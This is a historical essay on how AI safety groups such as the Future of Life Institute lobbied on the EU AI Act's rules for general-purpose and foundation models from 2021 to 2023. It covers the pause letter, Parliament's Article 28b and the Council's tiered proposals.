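# AI safety groups and the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

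## The first proposal and the case for covering general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2022

The EU AI Act sets rules for companies that sell or use artificial intelligence in the European Union. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the final text appeared in the Union's Official Journal in July 2024. Between those dates, lawmakers added duties for developers of general-purpose AI, which the Commission had left out. This kind of AI can do many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk.

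From 2021, several AI safety groups, whose main concern is large-scale or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, pressed for the law to cover such systems. The main ones were the Future of Life Institute (FLI), two research centres in Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They were new to the debate, while digital rights groups, whose arguments mainly concern fundamental rights, discrimination and surveillance, had years of experience in it.

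Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then amend it separately. Once each has settled its own version, negotiators from both meet the Commission in private talks, called trilogues, to agree a single text that Parliament and Council must both approve. In the Council, the country holding the presidency, which rotates every six months, does the drafting. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021, followed by France and then Czechia in 2022. A small organisation with a usable draft amendment could therefore take it to several different policymakers.

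### Duties by intended purpose

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. The proposal banned a few practices outright and placed most of the duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system was high-risk depended on what it was for. Annex III of the proposal listed eight areas, and *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) gives examples including immigration, critical infrastructure and education. The provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the market, had to manage the system's risks, document it, check its training data and test its accuracy and security before selling it.

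The rules depended on an AI system's "intended purpose". CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes the Act's definition of the term as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This approach works well for software designed to rank job applicants but badly for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and sold for no particular use. GPT-3 could draft letters, translate, answer questions and write simple programs.

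Under the Commission's draft, a small firm that adapted GPT-3 to rank job applicants, a use on the high-risk list, would have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have owed all the documentation and testing, including checks on training data it had never seen. OpenAI had named no high-risk purpose, so it was hard to argue that it owed anything. A group of researchers led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute later made the same complaint in Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk, should not be excluded*, writing that the draft effectively exempted the original developers from several requirements. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, attributed the problem to the assumption that one company makes one system and answers for it. They counted seven ways companies actually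 divide the work.

### The groups and their money

FLI is a non-profit founded in 2014 around the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Its backers include Elon Musk, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, according to the Armenian news site NEWS.am, which summarised Politico's November 2022 profile of the institute. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts FLI's revenue at about $0.5 million in 2020 and $549.5 million in 2021, an increase that came mostly from cryptocurrency Buterin donated.

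Little of that money went to Brussels. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined in May 2021 to lead the European work, and by January 2022 the EU team was Brakel and one researcher, Risto Uuk. By the time of the Politico profile it had three members. In the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, FLI declared spending of €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*, which quotes FLI's statement, adds that the sum covers salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, and that the register showed six people filling the equivalent of 3.25 full-time posts. Spending in the years most relevant to this history is harder to establish, because since September 2021 the register has not required non-commercial bodies to declare a lobbying budget. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) notes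 this gap in its entry for another AI safety group, which has the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists.

FLI also supplied information about the law it was lobbying on. It set up a website on the Act, and Uuk began a fortnightly newsletter. FLI now advertises more than 40,000 subscribers on the signup page (Uuk, 2021, *The AI Act*) and calls the newsletter the "go-to resource" for EU policymakers. The newsletter was still running in late November 2026, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

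The Cambridge researchers worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is funded largely by a grant from the Leverhulme Trust. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One of the researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises on the Act's enforcement. The Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021. Among the centre's main funders was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity.

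### What they asked for in August 2021

Six researchers, five of them from Cambridge, sent the fuller of the two submissions, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They broadly welcomed the proposal and asked for specific changes to its articles.

Clarke and colleagues wanted the Act to cover harm to society. The Commission had tied high risk to a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. The researchers gave the example of a digital assistant that quietly favours certain products or ideologies, which may shift markets and elections without harming any single user much. They asked that such harm be a ground for adding systems to the high-risk list, and that every provider of a high-risk system assess it. Under Article 7, the Commission could add new uses only within the eight listed areas, and they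 proposed deleting the clause that imposed this limit.

They named GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero as examples of general-purpose systems, and described a provider that fine-tunes a general language model for legal or medical decisions. The proposal left it unclear whether the original developer or the provider adapting the model had to meet the requirements, and they warned that this could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to settle the question before such systems dominated the market. But they did not draft an article, and they wrote of "high-risk uses" of general systems, so they were still thinking within the Commission's scheme.

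Other requests were closer to technical AI safety. The researchers proposed listing red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, among the measures that providers "may" take. They asked for an anonymised European database of AI safety incidents, which the Commission could build from the serious-incident reports that providers already had to file. They suggested adding a sentence to Article 15 on ensuring "specification, assurance and alignment", where alignment means making a system pursue the aims its designers intended. They also wanted the Commission to be able to require additional information in the public database of high-risk systems, such as a model's parameter count or the computation used to train it. The adopted Act made training computation the measure of systemic risk.

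At least one AI safety group had raised the issue of general-purpose AI before the Commission proposed the Act, and more than two years before ChatGPT drew popular attention to it. In June 2020, when the Commission had published only a White Paper, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) asked in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* that the requirements reach "suppliers of multi-purpose AI components" and that developers keep records of computation and of incidents. The Commission nonetheless left general-purpose AI out of its April 2021 proposal.

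The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* is dated 4 August 2021. According to *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, a set of literature notes from an AI ethics site in Utrecht, its three headings covered the full and future risks of AI, fundamental rights and European innovation. Under the first heading, FLI went further than the Cambridge group. It expected future systems to be more general than GPT-3, so it wanted a "complete risk assessment" covering every use the provider intended and any misuse it could foresee, rather than just a short list of stated purposes. The passage appears in a companion set of notes, *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, whose author objects that a creative user can always find another misuse and that no law could address them all. FLI conceded part of this in 2022, writing that providers cannot foresee every misuse but are better placed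 than anyone else to try.

FLI also asked that AI doing the work of doctors, lawyers or financial advisers meet the same professional standards as those people. Belfield and colleagues had proposed much the same in 2020. In *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022), FLI also sought whistleblower protection for AI developers, who are sometimes the only people able to judge a system's risks. It wanted a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) confirming that developers could rely on the EU's whistleblower directive.

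### An argument without extinction

These texts contain almost no catastrophic-risk framing, which means arguing for a rule on the ground that AI could cause very large harm, such as mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control. The Cambridge submission does not mention extinction and uses the word "existential" only in the name of the authors' centre. The 2020 response comes closest, briefly mentioning advanced systems that are hard to understand and control. When FLI argued for regulating general-purpose AI in May 2022, it cited anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide.

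FLI stated its aims differently to different audiences. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with effective altruists in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk gave their first European priority as mitigating "the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". On FLI's website about the Act, the first priority in *About us* is to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". This difference is easy to overstate, since the institute's name and mission were public. But the lawmakers who read the amendments had a case for them that did not depend on any view about extinction, so it is hard to attribute later support for the amendments to fear of extinction.

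Politico reported in its 2022 profile, according to NEWS.am, that some people worried FLI represented a preoccupation with unlikely threats that could distract from more pressing problems, though most agreed that it had been effective. In the article, Brakel cited harms that had already happened, including plane crashes in which pilots could not override an autopilot, and called them "AI safety failures today" that might worsen as systems grew more powerful. Brakel and Uuk had answered a friendlier version of the question in the January session by saying that work on present and future harms "can go hand in hand". They could cite FLI's support for a statement on the Act by European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups.

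I think that reply is fair for the requests of this period.

Mandatory testing of general models before sale would catch biased models as well as dangerous ones. The 2021 and 2022 papers appear to propose nothing that would have required digital rights groups to compromise.

### FLI's draft articles

In March 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) turned its general request into legal text, which it reissued in May as a separate paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). FLI first proposed to define general-purpose systems by their ability to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition or translation, and by their multiple purposes. An image recognition system may be intended to spot signs of skin cancer or potholes in roads. A system that can do both has two quite different purposes, and a general-purpose system may have many more, along with uses that nobody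 intended.

The example is clear, but the definition is loose. It would cover a plain translation tool, which performs a generally applicable function but is hardly what FLI was worried about. FLI staff and co-authors returned to the problem that October in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022).

Article 4a listed the provider's duties:

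- meet Article 15 of the proposal, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in full;
- meet the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible";
- assess reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- give users and others in the supply chain instructions and safety information;
- check regularly for new risks, including those that come to light in novel uses;
- register the system in the EU's public database.

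FLI's reason for placing these duties on the developer was that a flaw in one general model spreads to every product built on it.

Article 4b required a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an independent accredited body before sale. The body would examine the developer's quality management and technical documentation before the developer could affix the CE mark. The Commission had let the providers of most systems on its high-risk list assess themselves, so FLI was asking for a stricter check on a general model than on most software for ranking job applicants.

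Article 4c covered downstream companies. Anyone who sold a general-purpose system under their own name, changed its purpose or substantially modified it would count as "one of the providers". FLI explained that several companies could then be responsible at once. But its draft also made the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", and those conditions are the same three cases, so a developer's lawyer could have argued that the developer was no longer responsible when one of them applied.

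The economic argument was the most important. FLI reasoned that if the developer tested the model once, the hundreds of firms building on it would have less to do, and the developers were almost all large American or Chinese companies, while many of the builders were small European ones. FLI credited the core of this argument to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI. ALLAI had argued that leaving out general-purpose systems would put the whole burden of compliance on downstream users, who might find the task technically impossible. It said that even with the developer's help, these users would still depend on the developer and have no proper means of redress if the system caused damage. Small firms made a similar case through the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which asked in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that providers of large language models "carry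 a fair share of the burden".

ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, and Tegmark spoke at a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022. Muller compared general-purpose AI to a chemical, whose maker may not know what buyers will do with it but is still responsible for it. Tegmark asked the MEPs to apply Article 15 to general-purpose systems. Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, also reports support from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wanted the large vendor to assess accuracy and fairness at the source. Jones quotes Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act, as saying that it should have "as few exclusions as possible".

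Some MEPs were already acting on general-purpose AI. FLI noted in March that Axel Voss, a German conservative, had put a version of its recommendation on the subject into a draft opinion. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner later told Politico that FLI's staff were "rather pragmatic" and had legal and technical expertise. This shows that FLI had access and a good reputation, but not whether Voss's office took the idea from FLI, from ALLAI or from its own reading of the draft Act.

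In January 2022, Uuk named the Centre for the Governance of AI among the organisations starting to contribute to EU policy. Its best-known work on the Act from that year was research, rather than amendments like those FLI was circulating. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably shape products and laws outside Europe, which is much of the reason groups with worldwide concerns worked on EU policy. Jonas Schuett, a research fellow at the centre, wrote a detailed legal analysis of Article 9, the risk management provision, to help providers comply and to inform revisions of the draft.

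### The Council's answer

The first official text to name general-purpose AI went against what the safety groups wanted. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency added Article 52a, under which placing a general-purpose system on the market did not by itself bring it under the Act. Whoever put the system to a regulated use became the provider. This cleared up the uncertainty that Clarke and colleagues had complained of, but it put the duties on those downstream of the developer. Tegmark's appeal to Parliament in March 2022 was aimed at this exemption.

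France reversed course in May 2022 with a text that required builders of general-purpose AI to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain a risk management system. This matched the first duty in FLI's Article 4a and part of the second. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported the change under the heading "France backs major FLI position" and mentioned that FLI had just held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants. FLI had also been in contact with the French government, one of several it approached. The sequence is consistent with FLI having influenced France, but ALLAI and others were asking for the same change, and member states had been commenting on the Slovenian article for months.

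Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI, but not in the way FLI proposed. In a November 2022 brief, it argued for sharing responsibility along the supply chain. It warned that the full burden of compliance would discourage developers from publishing open-source models, which would hamper the outside research that finds safety and security flaws. FLI's draft articles made no exception for open-source developers.

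Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. A general-purpose system that could be used as a high-risk system, or as part of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements. FLI and the Cambridge researchers got the principle they had asked for, a duty on the original developer that applied before any customer chose a high-risk use. The details were much weaker than FLI's draft. The requirements would bind developers only after the Commission had adapted them in a further legal act, due within 18 months of the law taking effect. Developers would assess their own compliance, with no independent check. They could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, if they did so in good faith. Both groups had also wanted the Commission to be able to add new areas to the high-risk list, but the Council's position did not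 allow this.

The question remained open in Parliament. In March 2023, *General Purpose AI* (Muller, 2023) described proposals there that ranged from excluding general-purpose systems completely to giving them a separate status. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers' vote, so by March MEPs were debating a technology that their voters had tried themselves.

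## The pause letter and Parliament's response, March to July 2023

In March 2023, while Parliament's lead negotiators were still deciding what to do about systems like ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter that made news around the world.

### What FLI asked for

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, that same month. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Research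 in general could continue. FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would not affect systems already on the market.

FLI mainly argued that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their developers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether society should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace humans, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". It said such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". FLI had made almost none of these points in its EU papers of 2021 and 2022, where it based its case on biased models and the burden on small firms.

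FLI listed its policy requests near the end of the letter: new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people tell real content from synthetic, auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption from AI. The letter does not mention the EU or the AI Act.

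FLI's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, two co-founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also signed. The page is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives 29 March, the day the press reported the letter, as the date Bengio and hundreds of others signed.

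### The negotiators' reply

On 17 April, 12 members of the European Parliament published *A call to action on very powerful AI*. All 12 had a formal role in the Act, and they included almost everyone who would decide Parliament's text. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, were the two lead negotiators, or rapporteurs. Eight more were shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate on behalf of their political groups: Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune for the centre-right European People's Party, Petar Vitanov for the social democrats, Svenja Hahn for the liberals, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak for the Greens, and Kosma Złotowski and Rob Rooken for the European Conservatives and Reformists. The other two, Eva Maydell and Marcel Kolaja, had written opinions on the Act for the industry and culture committees.

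The MEPs began by conceding that AI was advancing faster and less predictably than policymakers had expected. They wrote that the Act dealt with specific high-risk uses and now needed complementary preliminary rules for powerful general-purpose systems. They explained that the public's sudden access to powerful AI and the past year's rapid improvement had prompted them "to pause and reflect on our work", the only use of the word "pause" in their letter.

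The MEPs turned to FLI's letter only after this. They shared "some of the concerns" in it and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without saying which. (TNW quoted them as calling the statements "unnecessarily alarmist", which is harsher than what they wrote.) They also said they agreed with FLI's "core message", which they described as the need for "significant political attention". That is a generous paraphrase of a demand to stop training large models, and the MEPs did not endorse a pause of any length.

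They ended with one commitment of their own and four appeals to others:

- They were "determined to provide, within the framework of the AI Act", rules tailored to foundation models, Parliament's term for broadly trained models that others adapt.
- They asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit to agree on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI.
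- They asked the heads of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council to draw up a preliminary agenda for the summit, and wanted Parliament and the US Congress involved.
- They asked democracies to consider how to govern such AI, and other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to show restraint.
- They asked companies to make their models safe, be more open with regulators and "maintain control over the evolution of the artificial intelligence they are building".

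The non-binding appeal to companies was the closest the MEPs came to addressing FLI's fear of losing control. The commitment on foundation models was the only item they could deliver themselves. It also settled a disagreement in Parliament, where some MEPs had favoured a separate law for general-purpose AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position*.

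### The argument from present harm

Like FLI, the AI Now Institute pressed Parliament that month. On 13 April (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*), it released a policy brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West led the work with Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla and two others. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief.

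They argued that general-purpose models had already caused wide-ranging harm, and that the companies building products on them could not repair the damage. They said the law had to cover the original developer, who chose the data and the design. Otherwise developers could profit from downstream applications without taking responsibility for them. They also wanted to stop developers from escaping their duties with a standard legal disclaimer. The Council's 2022 position allowed something very similar, because it exempted developers who excluded high-risk uses in their instructions.

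In the first footnote of the pause letter, FLI cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper Gebru had co-written on the harms of large language models. Gebru was nevertheless among the critics who accused FLI of promoting science-fiction scenarios and neglecting problems people already had. AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group, called the talk of doom a "red herring" and, on the same page, demanded that the Act regulate general-purpose AI.

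The two camps could make the same request because both traced the problems to the development of the underlying model. A small firm that uses a model to screen job applicants can do little about prejudice the model absorbed from its training data, and even less about behaviour that the model's own developer cannot predict. In both cases, a rule based on the final product's intended purpose applies too late and to the wrong company. An MEP who dismissed the risk of extinction could therefore vote for duties on developers as readily as one who feared it, so the vote is poor evidence of either camp's influence.

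They differed on which models to cover. FLI worried about the few systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kak and her co-authors wanted a broad category that went well beyond chatbots, and recommended the Council's definition. They also warned against writing narrow testing methods into the law, since companies could turn these into a box-ticking exercise. Parliament chose a narrower category than Kak and her co-authors wanted, though it set no threshold for a model's power.

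### Article 28b

The political groups reached a deal on 27 April that included no pause. That same day, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, joined an online debate on how Europe might turn a pause into policy (SNV, *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*). Two committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

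The rules for foundation models were in a new Article 28b. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition: a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. Before putting such a model on the market, its provider had to:

- work with independent experts to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to democracy, the rule of law, the environment and people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and document the risks it could not remove;
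- use only datasets that it had vetted, checking the sources for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them throughout development;
- follow standards for saving energy and reducing waste, once these existed, and make the model's consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building on the model;
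- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database, with details of its data sources, capabilities, test results and the computing power used to train it.

The provider also had to keep the technical documentation for ten years. In addition, providers of generative AI such as ChatGPT had to make clear that people were dealing with AI or its output, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. According to *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*, a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, some committee members had first wanted to ban training on copyrighted material.

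Article 28b also applied to open-source models. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) notes that a company counted as a provider even if it gave its model away, while those who only used a foundation model had no duties under the article.

Article 28b does not list mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control among its harms. Its vocabulary is conventional except for the word "corrigibility", which AI safety researchers use for a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Someone involved in the drafting had therefore probably come across their work, directly or through advisers.

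Article 28b resembles the amendments FLI drafted in 2022 more than it does the pause letter. FLI had asked for an assessment of foreseeable misuse, instructions for downstream firms and registration in the EU database, and the article has a version of each. But the Commission's 2021 proposal already contained similar duties for high-risk systems, and anyone extending that proposal to foundation models would have started from them. FLI did not get the third-party conformity assessment it had asked for. Parliament required independent experts to take part in the testing but did not require an accredited body to approve the model before sale. Even so, in a July paper for the trilogues, the Future of Life Institute (2023) praised Parliament for placing most of the responsibility on the builders of general-purpose AI.

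### Which parts came before the letter

Parliament had begun this work before FLI called for a pause. Early in 2023, Benifei and Tudorache tried a cruder response to ChatGPT by adding AI-written text that readers could mistake for a person's to the high-risk list (IAPP, *EU Parliament considers compromise amendments to AI Act*). They dropped this by 26 April, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). On 9 March, one of the two told MLex that lawmakers would write provisions for systems such as ChatGPT (Wallace, 2023, *AI Act's definition of 'high risk' is final obstacle to a deal*).

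Five days later they had a proposal, which *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (Meyer, 2023) summarised from Euractiv's reporting. A draft dated 14 April, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), leaked a month after that, with Article 28b nearly complete. The MEPs signed their promise of rules for foundation models on 17 April, three days after the date on the draft.

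| Element | Proposal of 14 March, as Meyer summarised it | Draft of 14 April | Position of 14 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition based on broad data, generality and adaptability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside scrutiny of performance, predictability, interpretability and safety | Yes, through external audits | Yes, through independent experts | Yes, through independent experts |
| Record of risks the provider cannot remove | Yes | Yes | Yes |
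| Checks for bias in training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra duties for generative AI | No mention | Yes | Yes |
| Identity checks on business customers | No mention | Yes | No |
| Energy standards | No mention | No | Yes |

The core of Article 28b thus predates FLI's pause letter by at least eight days. The letter cannot have caused Parliament to regulate foundation models, though it may have affected the details or made the rules easier to defend.

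The most likely trace of the pause letter is a passage in the April draft that defines "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold". The draft assigned a new EU AI Office to set the threshold and to record and monitor such runs. This is close to FLI's request for tracking of large pools of computing power. Meyer's March account does not mention the passage, but it is a short summary of another outlet's report, so the omission proves little. The Cambridge researchers had also been asking for records of training computation since 2020. The wording on outside scrutiny, a central demand of the letter, seems to have softened after FLI published it, from external audits to the involvement of independent experts.

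Reporters at the time mostly attributed the change to ChatGPT. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023), published on 20 April, said that ChatGPT's rise had "brutally disrupted the debate" and delayed the committee vote. By 13 April, according to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023), it was clear that the law would include models like ChatGPT, but not how. Data protection authorities also added pressure. TNW reported that by the time the MEPs published their letter, France, Spain and Italy had opened investigations into ChatGPT, and Italy had temporarily banned it.

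### The lead negotiators on extinction

In *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Tudorache defended a single risk-based law for all sectors as the right way to regulate "at this stage".

In July 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) reported that Fortune had asked Benifei whether he shared the fear of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI poses a "risk of extinction". Benifei replied that existential risks "are there" and that people should neither underestimate nor "over-debate" them. Pressed further, he said, "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios." He objected to the debate about extinction if it distracted from what consumers were facing. He said the law was about employment, critical infrastructure, justice, democracy and fundamental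 rights, and gave the examples of biometric surveillance, predictive policing, defamatory deepfakes and discrimination in hiring.

Eleven weeks earlier, Benifei had signed a letter that urged restraint in the pursuit of "very powerful" AI and called on companies to keep control of what they were building. The two statements differ greatly in emphasis but do not contradict each other, since the April letter had already rejected FLI's alarmism. Its signatories were probably using the attention FLI had attracted to support rules that Benifei and Tudorache had proposed before the pause letter appeared, more than they were adopting FLI's view.

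## The final negotiations over foundation models, July 2023 to July 2024

The trilogues opened on 14 June 2023, directly after Parliament's vote. Negotiators began with less disputed parts of the Act and did not take up foundation models until October, which gave safety groups and companies four months to promote their own versions of the rules.

### FLI's requests in July 2023

In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked for one broad category of general-purpose AI systems that would include foundation models and generative AI. It would cover any system that could do a wide range of distinct tasks, "including some for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". They avoided Parliament's phrase "broad data at scale" because a developer might train a general system in a simulated environment with much less data. The duties in Parliament's Article 28b would apply to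 every system in the category.

Parliament had written those duties for foundation models only, which Brakel and Uuk took to mean models that other companies build on. A provider might then avoid the duties by selling its system only to end users, and European firms that wanted to build on it would lose access. Many developers do not decide beforehand which way they will sell. Brakel and Uuk illustrated the problem with three systems:

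| System | Foundation model? | Only generative? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | No, sold only as a stand-alone product | Yes |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Yes | No, it can also work as an agent |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind, then unreleased) | Unclear | No |

Parliament had defined a foundation model by its training data, generality and adaptability, so Claude would probably have qualified however Anthropic sold it. Under a narrower reading of the text, Claude and GPT-4 would have had different duties because of how their makers sold them. FLI was objecting to that reading, which a company's lawyers might well have tried.

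The second request was for "know your customer" checks, which banks already carry out. A provider would record how each business customer intended to use and modify the system, and regularly check that this was still true. If it found a risk, it would ask the customer to change course, or would restrict or withdraw the customer's access. Parliament had considered and dropped a similar rule that spring. Brakel and Uuk pointed out that Microsoft had proposed a version of the idea and that OpenAI supported such measures. They also suggested a recital to stop providers from using the checks to learn commercially sensitive facts about their customers.

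FLI repeated its 2022 request for third-party conformity assessment, with more detail about the tests. Auditors would look for "dangerous capabilities", unethical behaviour and potential use as a weapon. A developer would get its certificate only after showing that it had reduced the risks adequately and disclosed those that remained.

The other two requests concerned enforcement. FLI wanted to delete the Council's exemption for providers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, since large companies could use it to pass all the compliance work to small ones. It also wanted the EU to create a new agency, the AI Office, and require developers to disclose to it their release plans for systems still in development.

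FLI's language had changed since 2022, when the group cited harms that had already happened. Brakel and Uuk still mentioned bias, but added that general-purpose systems could help non-state groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply. They wanted the law to cover systems that act, for example by making dangerous chemicals, or that plan far ahead. They were much more reserved about loss of control than FLI had been in the pause letter four months earlier. They mentioned that models might cause harm through "technical alignment failures", but did not mention extinction.

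### How the negotiators came to tiers

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was less reserved in her State of the Union speech to Parliament on 13 September. She quoted a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published in May with the signatures of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. She urged the negotiators to finish the Act, which she called a blueprint for the world, but did not ask for any new provisions. The speech probably made talk of catastrophic risk more respectable in Brussels.

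Two weeks later, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers, with duties that increased with the risk. The lowest tier covered more than 400 providers of generative AI systems built on other models. The middle tier covered about 14 providers of "Type-I" general-purpose models, and the top tier about 10 providers of the most advanced "Type-II" models. The Future Society sorted models by how general their capabilities were, which it considered a good predictor of risk. Until better measures existed, regulators could estimate generality from the computing power used in training, which developers know in advance because it is a major part of their costs.

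Tiered rules departed from FLI's request for the same duties on every general-purpose system. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), from another safety group, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, argued that tiers would answer the complaint that the rules were too heavy for small providers, and that a law covering only a handful of companies could impose stricter duties on them. Bas wanted independent auditors to test the top models for deception and the ability to replicate themselves. Tiers based on capability also avoid the loophole FLI feared, because a company cannot move down a tier by refusing to sell to other developers.

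Microsoft also wanted tiers, but for nearly the opposite reason. It aimed to free all but the most capable models from obligations. *Byte by byte*, by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes a paper that Microsoft sent to EU governments on 13 October, asking for rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models". The press first reported the official plan for tiers four days later, so the watchdog concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. Since Microsoft and the safety groups both supported tiers, the tiers themselves are weak evidence of the groups' influence.

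Spain, which held the Council presidency, set out the official plan in a note of 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It had three parts:

- Every provider of a foundation model would document and evaluate it, give companies building on it the information they needed, and let them test it.
- Providers of "very capable" models would also assess and reduce systemic risks, submit to regular testing by outside experts whom the AI Office had vetted, and undergo compliance checks by independent auditors.
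- Providers of general-purpose systems with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users would have similar testing and risk duties because of their reach. Both numbers were provisional.

The presidency's examples of systemic risk were danger to life or to public health at large, and damage to democracy through mass disinformation. The presidency assigned enforcement to the AI Office, which it placed inside the Commission, partly to save money. FLI wanted an independent agency instead.

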